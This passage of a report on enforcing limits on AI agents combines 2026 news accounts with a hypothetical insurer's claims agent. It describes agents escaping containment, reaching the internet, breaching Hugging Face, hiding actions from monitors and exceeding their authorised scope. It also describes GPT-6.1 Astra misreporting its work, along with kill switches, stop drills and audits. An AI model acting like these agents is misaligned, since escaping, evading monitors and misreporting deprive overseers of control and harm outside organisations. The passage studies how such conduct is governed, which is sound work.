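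OpenAI halted the tests on 5 July, but restarted them two days later after repairing the weakness it had found. Some staff knew that agents were using the service to communicate, but the leaders responsible for the response did not, and the company had not yet understood what the messages and the internet access meant for containment. The agents were back on the internet the day after the restart. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, it should have responded sooner to some of the early signals.

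The shutdown was also incomplete at first. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload using the model's family was off, but on 29 July they found another version still running and shut it down. A firm without a full list of an agent's copies can easily make the same mistake.

Hugging Face caught and contained the attack without knowing who was behind it, and reported it to law enforcement. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI came forward five days after Hugging Face's disclosure. On 20 July, OpenAI had found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company so it could replace them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them during its own investigation, which helped both firms realise they were investigating the same incident. A firm should therefore notify others as soon as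 it has reason to think they are affected, because they may have evidence it lacks.

Notification took longer in a case involving Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The access took place in June and was discovered in August, and the government received a report on 10 September, at least ten days after the discovery. The insurer could avoid a similar delay by setting a deadline, such as 24 hours, for a first notice that contains only what it knows so far.

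OpenAI has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. According to Inc. Russia, California's attorney general sued the company on 16 November and asked for court orders to change how it tests models. SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, citing NBC News, reports the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but made only 27 public. No court has yet tested these allegations. OpenAI denies neglecting safety and says the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem that all large developers share.

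### OpenAI's training pauses

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had then paused reinforcement learning for the latest models it intended to release. The company moved staff to security and safety work and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it studied how models behaved in smaller runs. It restarted work one workload at a time, under tighter rules on network access and monitoring, and did not automatically allow even lower-risk cybersecurity tests to resume.

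Anthropic halted evaluations and training after its agents breached outside organisations, then restarted them in stages. A staged restart takes longer than switching everything on at once, but if the repair has failed, fewer agents are running when staff find out.

On 20 September, a model in training reached an outside chatbot. As mentioned earlier, a person began to review the alert within 18 minutes. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that staff shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, after "confusion around whether it should have been stopped". Almost 90 per cent of the time taken to stop the run therefore came after the review had begun.

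OpenAI had published its 30-minute rule for severe alerts a month earlier. If this alert counted as severe, staff took about five times as long as the rule allowed. The case suggests that a default has little value unless the people on duty know it applies to them, and that a firm should not let an automatic stop replace a clear instruction to staff.

OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and other tool use for its most capable models. News reports differ on what prompted this. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) links the pause to the incident of 20 September. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) notes that the announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had acted in unexpected ways on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume only when "confident"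 that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again.

Confidence is a weak condition for a restart, because nobody outside the company can check it. OpenAI later described more specific steps, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had teams of agents try to escape from the research environment, and in some cases they succeeded through previously unknown flaws. OpenAI repaired these flaws, improved its monitoring and shutdown systems, and resumed training on 1 October. It also barred the training environments from the internet.

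OpenAI said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially" exploit while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open whether a harder route exists. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported finding several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes.

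### A stop that does not rely on the agent

OpenAI also built a central stop system, which it describes in *Control Room*. Every research job receives an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks with Control Room before producing any output. If someone has stopped the job, the software produces none. A stop takes effect within 35 seconds of the instruction. If Control Room itself fails, models produce no output, so research halts instead of continuing unsupervised.

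CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* describes some limits of the kill switch. The program using the model may keep running after the stop, although it gets no further output from the model. The 35 seconds also exclude the time before someone gives the order to stop, which was the main delay in September. OpenAI has not published independent test results or said how often it has used the system.

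The insurer's payment system can do a similar job by checking a list of suspended agents before each payment. At the bank's limit of ten payments a minute, a 35-second delay would let through about six payments, worth up to £3,000 at £500 each. Under the insurer's cap of 40 an hour, the agent would probably make one payment or none. If the list is unavailable, refusing payments is the safe choice for small claims, but handlers need a separate way to pay urgent ones.

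### Conditions for a restart

The 7 July restart failed because OpenAI had fixed the weaknesses it knew about but did not understand how the agents' messages and internet access affected containment. Before the insurer restarts its claims agent, the owner and the department head should be able to answer yes to each of these questions.

- Do staff know why the agent paid customers twice, and can they reproduce the fault in the test system?
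- Has someone searched for the same cause in the insurer's other agents?
- Have staff removed everything the agent started and issued new credentials?
- Does the insurer know which customers it overpaid?
- Would the department now detect the same fault sooner?

After a breach, a company can easily fix the system that failed without checking whether others could fail in a similar way. In October 2011, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used test data by mistake. It fixed that system but did not broadly consider whether its other systems could also send wrong orders. The SEC criticised it for responding to earlier incidents with changes that would only prevent the exact same problem from recurring.

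To test a repair, the insurer can run recorded claims through the agent in the test system. Suppose the agent had been paying one claim in 50 twice. If the repaired agent processed 150 claims without a double payment, the insurer could be 95 per cent confident only that the rate was now below about one in 50. After 1,500 such claims, it could be equally confident that the rate was below about one in 500. Software can count the double payments, so the larger test needs little extra staff time.

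The agent could then return in stages. For two days, a handler approves every payment. For the next two weeks, the agent can make payments of up to £200 without approval, and after that its normal ceiling applies again. The department should set a date for each change and decide on that date whether to proceed. Without dates, the owner may raise the ceiling early, or everyone may forget that the lower one was temporary.

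Sometimes nobody can find the cause, because an agent may not repeat its mistake when staff give it the same claim. The insurer could then restart the agent only with a person approving each payment, which moves the use from Tier 1 to Tier 2, or replace the agent with simpler software.

### Agent errors, wrong settings and evasion

An investigation should establish whether the agent made a mistake, the settings did not match the policy, or staff deliberately got around the policy, because each needs a different remedy. The Business Times' *Agentic AI needs an undo button* draws part of this distinction when it compares incidents at AI developers. At Anthropic and Meta, staff had misconfigured the test environments and accidentally given models internet access. At OpenAI in July, the models exploited a previously unknown weakness.

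At the insurer, the agent might mistake a resubmitted invoice for a new one and pay it again, even though all its settings are correct. The department would add a software check for duplicates and perhaps lower the agent's tier. If an engineer had typed the payment ceiling as £5,000 instead of £500, the agent could pay £3,000 without exceeding the limit in the system. The insurer would correct the setting and have a second person check such changes. If a claims manager had used a colleague's login to approve payments and clear a backlog, the problem would be the manager's conduct, which retraining the agent would not fix.

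Many breaches have more than one cause. In OpenAI's September incident, a configuration error left a gap, and the model used it for something outside its task. The insurer should record every cause, because any it leaves out may not get fixed. At Knight, a technician missed a server, but the firm also did not require a second person to check the work, so punishing the technician would not have made the next installation any safer.

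Sanctions should depend more on what a person knew and did than on how much money the insurer lost. An engineer who mistypes a ceiling and reports it the same day should face no penalty, even if the mistake was expensive. Someone who repeatedly skips the required check could lose the right to change agents' settings. A manager or director who knowingly evades an approval should face the firm's normal disciplinary process, including possible dismissal. The department should supply the facts but let someone else decide the penalty, since the department may be partly to blame for missing the breach.

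ITWeb quotes Arthur Goldstuck, who runs the research firm World Wide Worx, as saying that only guardrails with serious consequences for AI developers, such as jail time, will work. Whether or not he is right about developers, an employer that punished every mistake severely would probably hear about fewer of them. Before punishing someone for evading a control, the insurer should ask why they did it. If ten people have avoided the same approval checkpoint because requests wait there for three days, the insurer should fix the delay as well as deal with the people.

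### Protecting people who report problems

Staff often see a problem before the monitoring software does, as the OpenAI team did in late May. OpenAI has not suggested that anyone discouraged that team from speaking, but the team's observations did not reach the people who later needed them. Protection from retaliation would not have been enough, because a report also has to go to someone who can act on it.

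The insurer could let any employee or contractor report concerns directly to the monitoring department, anonymously if they prefer. The department would reply within two working days and say what it had done. Duty officers would be able to search the reports by agent, so that someone reading an alert at night could see if a colleague had noticed something similar a month earlier. Reports about the department should go to internal audit.

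Managers can retaliate without dismissing anyone, for example by giving the person who made a report a poor review or removing them from a project. The policy should treat this as a separate breach. For a year after someone reports under their own name, a person outside their division could check any decision about their pay, review or job. People who report their own mistakes should get credit for it, because otherwise they have a good reason to wait and see whether anyone notices.

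### Exceptions that expire

A firm can reduce evasion by allowing exceptions to the policy on request. After a storm, for example, the head of claims can ask for one, and the department can grant it with conditions. The record should state who approved the exception, when it ends, which limit changes, why, and what extra checks apply.

Software should enforce the end date of an exception. In the earlier example, a one-day exception to the agent's volume cap almost quadrupled the possible loss. The insurer carries that extra risk for one day if the payment system restores the old cap at midnight. If an engineer has to remember to restore it, the higher cap may still be in place months later, when nobody is watching the agent more closely than usual.

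Extending an exception should require a new request with figures on how the agent performed under it. If the head of claims asks for the same exception every month, the normal limit is probably wrong, and the insurer should review it openly instead of renewing the exception. A breach should end any exception that applies to the agent involved. Otherwise the agent could pass its restart tests at the normal limit and then go back to work at a higher one.

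## Why firms fail to enforce their own limits

A monitoring department can have a charter, good logs and a working stop procedure and still fail to enforce the policy. The limits usually go unenforced without anyone deciding to abandon them, for example when a manager has a deadline and the one engineer who could check the agent is busy until next month.

### Ethics staff without formal power

Before technology companies had AI agents to govern, they hired staff to make their AI products fairer and less harmful. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of whom held or had held such roles. They also spent about 40 hours at public talks, conferences and webinars, but did not observe the work inside companies. Many of the more than 150 people they contacted declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements, so the sample may be unusual.

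The ethics staff mostly found their colleagues friendly and willing to help, but could not require a change before a launch. Senior managers seldom backed them when a change would cause delay. Product managers controlled the time and money, so the ethics staff had to persuade them. One interviewee rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with engineers and instead offered to help them make a better product.

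Ali and colleagues describe this as decoupling, in which formal policy has little connection to daily practice or outcomes. A firm can hold every review meeting its policy requires and still release the product unchanged. The study is dated and concerned fairness more than autonomy, but a department that can only advise on agents would be in much the same position.

### Rewards for speed

Managers often gain from launching an agent early, while the department takes the blame for delay. Suppose the hypothetical insurer could save £10,000 a week by upgrading its claims agent, but the department wants two weeks to test the upgrade. Suppose also that skipping the test would carry a 10 per cent chance of a fault costing £400,000. The insurer should wait, because the delay would cost £20,000 and the expected loss without the test is £40,000.

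The head of claims weighs the launch differently because she earns an £8,000 bonus if the upgrade goes live this quarter. The insurer takes the bonus back if a fault appears, but launching now is still worth £7,200 to her on average and missing the quarter is worth nothing, so she has a reason to launch. The insurer would do better to pay the bonus only for upgrades that have passed the test, and to extend her deadline by however long the department takes.

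The department has the opposite problem, because everyone can see the £20,000 delay but not the fault that the test prevented. One person Ali and colleagues interviewed had tried, as an intern, to prove that his company would lose less money by slowing down its product than by not doing so. He found the standard of proof almost impossible to meet. The insurer can avoid that argument by having the department and the owner agree on both estimates before testing starts and record them together.

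Ethics staff had better results when teams consulted them at the design stage, but many teams came just before launch, when changes were expensive. Late first contact is therefore a useful warning sign, and the insurer could record how many days before each planned launch the department first heard of it. Targets for how much staff use AI, such as the one Amazon set for its developers, add to the pressure on teams.

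Someone who objects without formal power also takes a personal risk. One interviewee left a company where he had started the AI ethics work because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch and had no protection if he did. A duty officer who can cite the charter is applying a rule, which is easier to defend than a personal opinion.

### Information from the teams being watched

If a department hears about faults only from the team that runs an agent, it cannot tell whether a low number of reports means that the agent has few faults or that the team reports few of them. Ali and colleagues spoke to a director who had never consulted his company's fairness team and said that fairness problems rarely surfaced because the company was well managed. But academics had publicly criticised the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

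The insurer can estimate how many faults it is missing by having two groups look for them separately. Suppose the claims team reports 20 faults in three months, and the department, without seeing that list, finds 15 in its own samples. Five faults are on both lists, so the department found a quarter of the faults that the claims team reported. If it also found a quarter of all faults, there were about 60. The two lists together contain 30 different faults, so about 30 remain undiscovered.

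The estimate assumes that the two groups search independently. If both mostly notice the obvious faults, the true total is higher than the estimate. The clearest warning sign is a department that got its entire list from the agent's owner.

Reorganisations make the dependence worse, because the department loses the people who would have told it things informally. An intern in the study had three managers in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a team still exists. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI disbanded the team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. The insurer could require the risk committee's consent before anyone splits or merges the monitoring department, and keep the reasons for past decisions in the inventory so that they are still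 available after the people who made those decisions leave.

### Too few reviewers and too many unapproved agents

People who understand both AI agents and risk are scarce, and the departments that enforce limits compete for them with the teams that build agents. Bosch and colleagues interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including banking, insurance and government. They chose senior experts partly because so few people have substantial experience of the technology.

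A small shortage of reviewers can cause a long delay. If requests arrive at random and take varying amounts of time, a standard formula for a single queue gives:

average weeks to a decision = 1 ÷ (reviews the department can complete a week − requests a week)

If the insurer's department can complete five reviews a week, the waits are as follows.

| Requests a week | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|
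| 3 | Half a week |
| 4 | 1 week |
| 4.5 | 2 weeks |
| 4.9 | 10 weeks |

If five or more requests arrive each week, the backlog keeps growing. Under the charter, overdue requests would go to the chief risk officer, who would end up deciding most requests.

An employee who expects to wait ten weeks for approval may install an assistant that afternoon without it. The department then receives fewer requests and may think the problem has eased. A fall in requests is therefore a bad sign if spending on AI services is rising. Policies can also lag far behind use. A manager at a national government ministry told Bosch and colleagues that 94 per cent of its staff used generative AI every day while the ministry was still writing the relevant policies. That is one person's account, and it covers chatbots as well as agents.

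The insurer can shorten the queue by publishing a list of low-risk uses with standard limits. Staff can register a listed use and start it the same day. If 1.9 of the 4.9 weekly requests qualify, the other three wait half a week on average. This costs much less than hiring another reviewer, but somebody has to check that the registered uses match the list.

A firm can move people who build AI systems to the department that reviews them, where they can do the harder reviews. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff from its model-building teams to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and is moving more than 100 others. The insurer might borrow one engineer for a year. The engineer should not review agents they built, and the head of the review department should write their appraisal, because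 someone who expects to return to their old team may not want to annoy it.

### Exceptions that become normal

Each exception that ends without harm makes the next one easier to approve, even though the risk may be real. If a relaxed limit carries a 2 per cent chance of a serious loss each month, the chance of a whole year without one is 0.98¹², or about 78 per cent. After 12 months without a serious loss, the head of claims will probably say that the old limit was unnecessary, and the record will seem to support her.

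Exceptions can also increase each other's risk. The insurer's tightest caps allow 20 payments an hour of up to £200, which puts £12,000 at risk over three hours. One exception raises the volume to 75 an hour, and another raises the maximum payment to £500. Over the same period, the first alone puts £45,000 at risk and the second £30,000, but together they put £112,500 at risk. Two approvers who each see only one request may never notice the combined risk.

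The department should therefore calculate the total exposure under all current exceptions before it grants another. It should also track what share of an agent's payments rely on an exception, because a rising share means that normal work no longer fits within the written limit. The insurer could make renewal harder by requiring a more senior approver each time and sending a third renewal to the risk committee.

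### Limits that fall behind the models

A limit can also fail when a company doesn't update it as its agents change. In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, the policy that links its models' capabilities to safeguards. Its models were reaching or crossing thresholds in the framework, which dates largely from 2023, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. The company also realised from the Hugging Face attack that its safety assumptions were not strong enough, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

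Testing can fall behind in the same way. Suppose the insurer's full test of a new model takes six weeks and its supplier releases a new model every eight. If the insurer switches on the day of release, it has valid results for only two weeks in every eight. It could stay on the old version until the test ends, if its contract allows this. An agent that passes every test easily is a warning sign, since the tests may no longer be hard enough to find its faults.

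Bosch and colleagues propose that safeguards have to match the authority a firm gives its AI. Too little oversight creates risk, and too much creates needless friction. They offer this as a hypothesis for others to test, and they did not choose their sample to be representative. Even so, when an owner asks for more autonomy for an AI, the department can ask which safeguard has been strengthened to match.

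Enforcement is also easier when a missing safeguard holds up the builders' own work. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, told reporters that staff could not proceed with their work until training runs met the new requirements. Such a rule gives engineers who want to continue a reason to help build the safeguard.

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Sometimes a firm changes the limit. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, required stronger safeguards as models became more capable. If a model reached the next level before the safeguards were ready, the company was to pause. Version 3.0, published on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge to pause.

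Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, partly because more powerful models were available by the time it ended. Second, governments had acted slowly and turned their attention to competitiveness. Third, some of the safeguards needed at higher levels looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. Firstpost reports that Anthropic also cited "heightened competition".

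*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, gives two further arguments for the change. Anthropic fears that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. The old policy also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because that could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. The insurer has a smaller version of this problem, because owners who dread the Tier 2 checks will be tempted to score their agents into Tier 1.

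Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added a list of nonbinding safety goals and a risk report published every three to six months. If it decides to proceed partly because a model adds little to existing risk, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, must approve the report. Staff can report violations anonymously, and an outside party checks each year whether the company has followed its main procedures.

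The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders believe Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some conclude AI developers' safety pledges are worthless. Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more. They also object that Anthropic still sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

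They still came to a more positive view, because they thought an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep. They point out that the old pledge had always been weaker than it looked. A footnote in the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" involving a reckless competitor. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, and the company later dropped the pledge.

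That defence is persuasive about honesty, but the department still lost a means of enforcement. A safety officer could in principle tell the chief executive under the old policy that the company had promised to stop, whereas now the officer can publish a report on the risk and the company can still go ahead. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more revisions between April and July, so the officer also has to keep track of which version applies.

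Later events offer some support for each side. On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that the company would stop if it ceased to believe that AI could be built safely. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models, and that Amodei described the delays as costly. A company can evidently slow down without a rule that forces it to. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and will judge for itself in January whether it has done enough.

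The same announcement gives a rough measure of how much competition weakens a voluntary limit. Amodei wants all developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try waiting 14 days on its own, less than a quarter of the shorter figure. Investors did not object to the delay, at least at first. Nolan reports that the shares rose about 7 per cent when the market opened.

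### The shelved release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to add to its products in October. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the company's safety team had found cases in which the model proceeded without asking permission, used outside tools when this was unsafe, or failed to tell users accurately what it had done. The model also did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. The original report did not identify them, according to Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

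In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and having it keep working when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting but worse at staying in scope.

Jain explained the decision, but the published accounts attribute it only to the company, so it is unclear who made it. In December 2023, ETV Bharat reported that OpenAI's leadership would make such decisions and its board could reverse them. Under the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. By November, OpenAI was saying that the group itself may decide whether safeguards are sufficient. In September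 the company was between versions, so the safety staff may have blocked the release themselves, or they may have advised against it and the leadership agreed.

The case shows that internal test results can stop a launch even the day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. It is much weaker evidence that the safety staff could have won an argument, because nobody has reported that a senior executive wanted to release the model anyway. Stopping the launch also did OpenAI limited harm, since it had added two models to its range the week before and said that others would follow soon, according to Israel National News' *OpenAI scraps new AI model release over safety standards*. OpenAI has also not published how many models did badly in such tests and were released anyway.

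Cancelling a release also doesn't restrict how a company uses the model internally. Jain said the company wants models to be safe internally too, but has an "extremely high bar" when it ships them to users. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing internally. OpenAI's training pauses dealt with that kind of danger, but they were a separate decision from cancelling the release.

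A better test of enforcement would be a case where the department refused approval, the chief executive wanted to go ahead, and the outcome is on record. Neither Astra nor Anthropic's delay is such a case.

### Can a firm police itself?

A firm creates the department that enforces its limits, pays for it and can rewrite its charter. The firm can therefore take back the department's power, and it has most reason to do so when the stakes are highest. In *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, Jackson (2026) thinks OpenAI made the right decision but that no private company should be making it. Developers profit from having the best model on sale, and some users responded to the delay by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI keeps behaving sensibly, a competitor may not. Arthur Goldstuck, quoted by ITWeb, compares companies that police themselves to a wolf guarding a henhouse.

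Defenders of internal departments can argue that nobody else has the same access or can act as quickly. OpenAI's staff began to review the September alert within 18 minutes, and no regulator could read an agent's logs and suspend it in that time. Outside advice is also easy to ignore. Ali and colleagues cite a survey in which 80 per cent of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the organisation did not carry out. But access helps only if someone uses it, and Hugging Face noticed the attack on its systems before OpenAI did.

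A firm can also discourage executives from overruling the department. If the chief executive has to sign the decision, give a reason and send both to the board with the department's objection, they can't later claim that nobody warned them. The decision is also harder to hide if staff can safely report it. These measures work best when an executive wants something that is bad for the firm, because the board then has a strong reason to object.

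A firm's internal controls are much weaker when the firm gains and outsiders bear the loss. Suppose a release would earn a developer £40 million and cause expected harm of £100 million, of which the developer would bear £30 million through fines, lawsuits and lost customers. The release would leave the developer £10 million better off and everyone else £70 million worse off. Even with an accurate department, a complete record and an attentive board, the firm could still go ahead if the board considers only the firm's money. The release would stop being profitable if the developer bore more than 40 per cent of the harm, and an outside body with the power to forbid it could block it even if it were profitable.

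CBS News reports that David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser on AI, has said AI companies should manage any safety risks themselves. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, disagrees. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei's proposed law would let regulators block a release, and even internal training, if they judged the risk unacceptable. The law would also bind Anthropic's competitors, so Amodei has both commercial and safety reasons to want it.

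The insurer's claims agent has both kinds of problem. When it overpays customers, the insurer loses money, and its enforcement department can expect the board's support. When it wrongly refuses claims, the insurer saves money at its customers' expense. The department can still find those refusals, but the insurer also needs someone outside with the power to make it pay, such as a regulator or an independent complaints body.

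## Testing and auditing the policy and the department

A firm can have every document that a good policy requires and still not know whether its limits work. In *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), carried by Khaleej Times, Reuters cited unnamed sources who said three US regulators were questioning banks about their AI agents. The regulators were the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. They asked what limits banks set, whether banks could trace and audit an agent's decisions, and how they would shut an agent down. The hypothetical insurer could answer such questions with four tests.

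### Four tests

Testers first attempt forbidden actions in a copy of the claims system that has a dummy payment service. The policy requires approval for payments above £500, so they ask the claims agent to pay £600 without it. They then use the agent's credentials to send the same request directly to the payment system, bypassing the model. If the agent declines but the direct request succeeds, the limit is only an instruction to the model, even if the policy calls it a system-level limit. If the payment system blocks both attempts, the limit works, and the testers check that the log recorded both attempts and that someone received an alert.

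They should also try less obvious cases, such as two payments of £300 on one claim, or a payment while the approval software is down. One attempt is usually enough to test a fixed permission, but an agent may follow a written instruction once and ignore it the next time, so testers need hundreds of attempts to estimate how often it fails. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary, or if a new model, prompt or supplier's change alters its behaviour. The insurer should therefore repeat the tests after each such change. It should also check that the copy's settings match the live ones, because otherwise the tests don't show how the live system behaves.

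The next test is an unannounced stop drill. An internal auditor plants a false alert at 3 a.m. on a Sunday and measures the time until the claims agent can no longer act. The drill should stop the real agent, because a drill that ends when somebody answers the phone doesn't test the switch. At the £400 an hour assumed earlier for handlers' time, a 15-minute stop costs £100. One executive knows about the drill beforehand and can call it off if a real emergency begins.

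While the agent is off, the auditor checks that all its logins have stopped working, that no scheduled job is still running and that a handler can pay an urgent claim by hand. The auditor can also ask the duty officer to restart the agent with only the owner's consent. The officer should refuse. In September, a training run at OpenAI that should have stopped automatically continued until staff shut it down. A drill might have revealed the fault beforehand.

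A few successful drills are weak evidence that a procedure works. A procedure that fails half the time still has about a 6 per cent chance of passing four drills in a row. The insurer could hold a full drill every quarter and check every week whether the duty officer answers a page at night, which is the easiest part to test.

The auditor then takes a sample of agents from the inventory, compares the tools and access listed for each with the credentials it actually holds, and asks the named owner to confirm the entry. One likely finding is access that an engineer expanded for a project and never cut back. PYMNTS's *OCC Brings Agentic AI Into Bank Examinations* reports similar advice from the law firm Polsinelli, which wants security teams to check whether agents have more access than they need.

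For each agent in the sample, the auditor also picks a recent action and tries to reconstruct it from the records. Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026) points out that records of approvals and interventions can help show whether human oversight was effective. A large payment approved within seconds, for example, suggests that oversight was ineffective.

To find agents missing from the inventory, the auditor also works backwards from live credentials, network traffic and expense claims to the matching entries.

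The last test is whether the department's refusals were upheld. Suppose the department refused 12 uses of AI last year. Seven never started. Two started after their owners fixed the problem and the department approved them, and one started after the chief executive overruled the department on the record. The other two are running, but nobody can produce a decision that allowed them. A refused use may come back under a new name or inside a supplier's product, so the auditor should search by purpose as well as by name.

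Approvals with conditions need the same check. If someone has removed the overnight hold on small payments, for example, the approval that depended on it no longer applies. A department that refused nothing all year also needs a closer look. Owners may have proposed only safe uses, or the department may approve every proposal, safe or not. The auditor can find out which by reading some of the approvals.

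### A scorecard for the insurer

The board's risk committee has no time to read the results for every agent, so the insurer gives it five measures. The values are assumed.

| Measure | Definition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Agents registered | Registered agents as a share of all agents found by any method | 40 of 50 (80 per cent) |
| Median time to stop | Middle value, over all drills and real stops, of the time from the start of a fault until the agent can no longer act | 40 minutes |
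| Expired exceptions still in use | Exceptions past their end date whose relaxed limit is still in force | 3 |
| Alerts unread after a day | Share of alerts that nobody has opened within one working day | 4 per cent |
| Decisions overruled | Refusals that an executive reversed on the record | 1 of 12 |

Each figure can improve while the insurer's control of its agents stays the same or gets worse. A second measure can reveal this.

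| Measure | How to game it | Second measure |
|---|---|---|
| Agents registered | Search less, so that fewer unregistered agents turn up | Unregistered agents that internal audit finds in its own search |
| Median time to stop | Hold the drills on weekday mornings | Longest time to stop, with nights and weekends shown separately |
| Expired exceptions still in use | Extend every exception just before it ends | Average length of an exception, including extensions |
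| Alerts unread after a day | Open alerts without reading them, or set the software to raise fewer | Share of planted breaches that lead to the right response |
| Decisions overruled | Press the department privately before it decides, or ignore its refusal | Refused uses found running, and sampled approvals that internal audit would have refused |

If the department stops checking expense claims, for example, it might find only 42 agents instead of 50. The registered share would rise to 95 per cent, although the eight unapproved agents the department missed would still be running.

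The median stopping time can hide the most expensive cases. Suppose the insurer has timed nine stops of its claims agent, which can pay out £20,000 an hour. Seven took place on weekdays and lasted between 25 and 50 minutes, while two on Saturday nights took three and four hours. The agent could have paid out about £13,000 during the median stop of 40 minutes, but £80,000 during the longest.

The figure for overruled decisions also understates how often the department's refusals failed. The chief executive reversed one refusal, but the auditor found two more refused uses running without permission, so a quarter of the refusals were either reversed or not followed. The committee should see both measures together. As with override rates, neither should become a target.

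### What internal audit adds

The monitoring department collects most of these figures, so someone else has to check them. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) describes internal audit as a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective. The team is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, usually through its audit committee. Non-executive board members work part-time and depend on executives for information. The chief risk officer reports how much risk the company is taking, and the head of internal audit tells the board how reliable that report is.

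At the insurer, the monitoring department would routinely test the limits by attempting forbidden actions, and internal audit would repeat a few of those tests. Internal audit would run the stop drills, the traces and the check on refusals itself, because these also test the monitoring department. The auditors should not help write the limits, because they would later be judging their own work.

Schuett argues that developers of the most advanced AI models need such a team because their own staff have strong reasons to be lenient. When he wrote, the main developers had promised to pause if their safeguards fell behind their models. Because a pause costs so much, staff are tempted to conclude that the safeguards are adequate and to follow the policy only superficially. The people who build a model often also test it, and may play down a worrying result. Internal auditors could attend the meetings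 where staff discuss results, interview those involved and look for dangerous abilities that nobody had tested for. They could also take reports from whistleblowers, who may trust them more than they trust management.

He acknowledges that audits create friction and could delay a release by weeks or months, and that senior managers often find informal ways to influence auditors who are supposed to be independent. The benefits also depend on the auditors' ability, and few people know both AI and auditing. Studies in other industries associate internal audit with stronger controls and better fraud prevention, but he found no studies of its benefits and limits at AI developers. He does not think these weaknesses outweigh the benefits, and he recommends using outside auditors as well. He observed that none of the leading developers seemed to have an internal audit function, but he relied on public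 information at the time, and the observation may be out of date.

A later paper, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), discusses what a company's auditors should examine, how much technical information they should see, whether they should be employees or outsiders, and how often they should conduct audits. Outside auditors may be more independent, but the company has to share its secrets with more people. Frequent audits keep up with the technology but interrupt more work. The insurer might employ one auditor who knows the business and hire a specialist for a few weeks a year to test the agents.

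### Effective challenge

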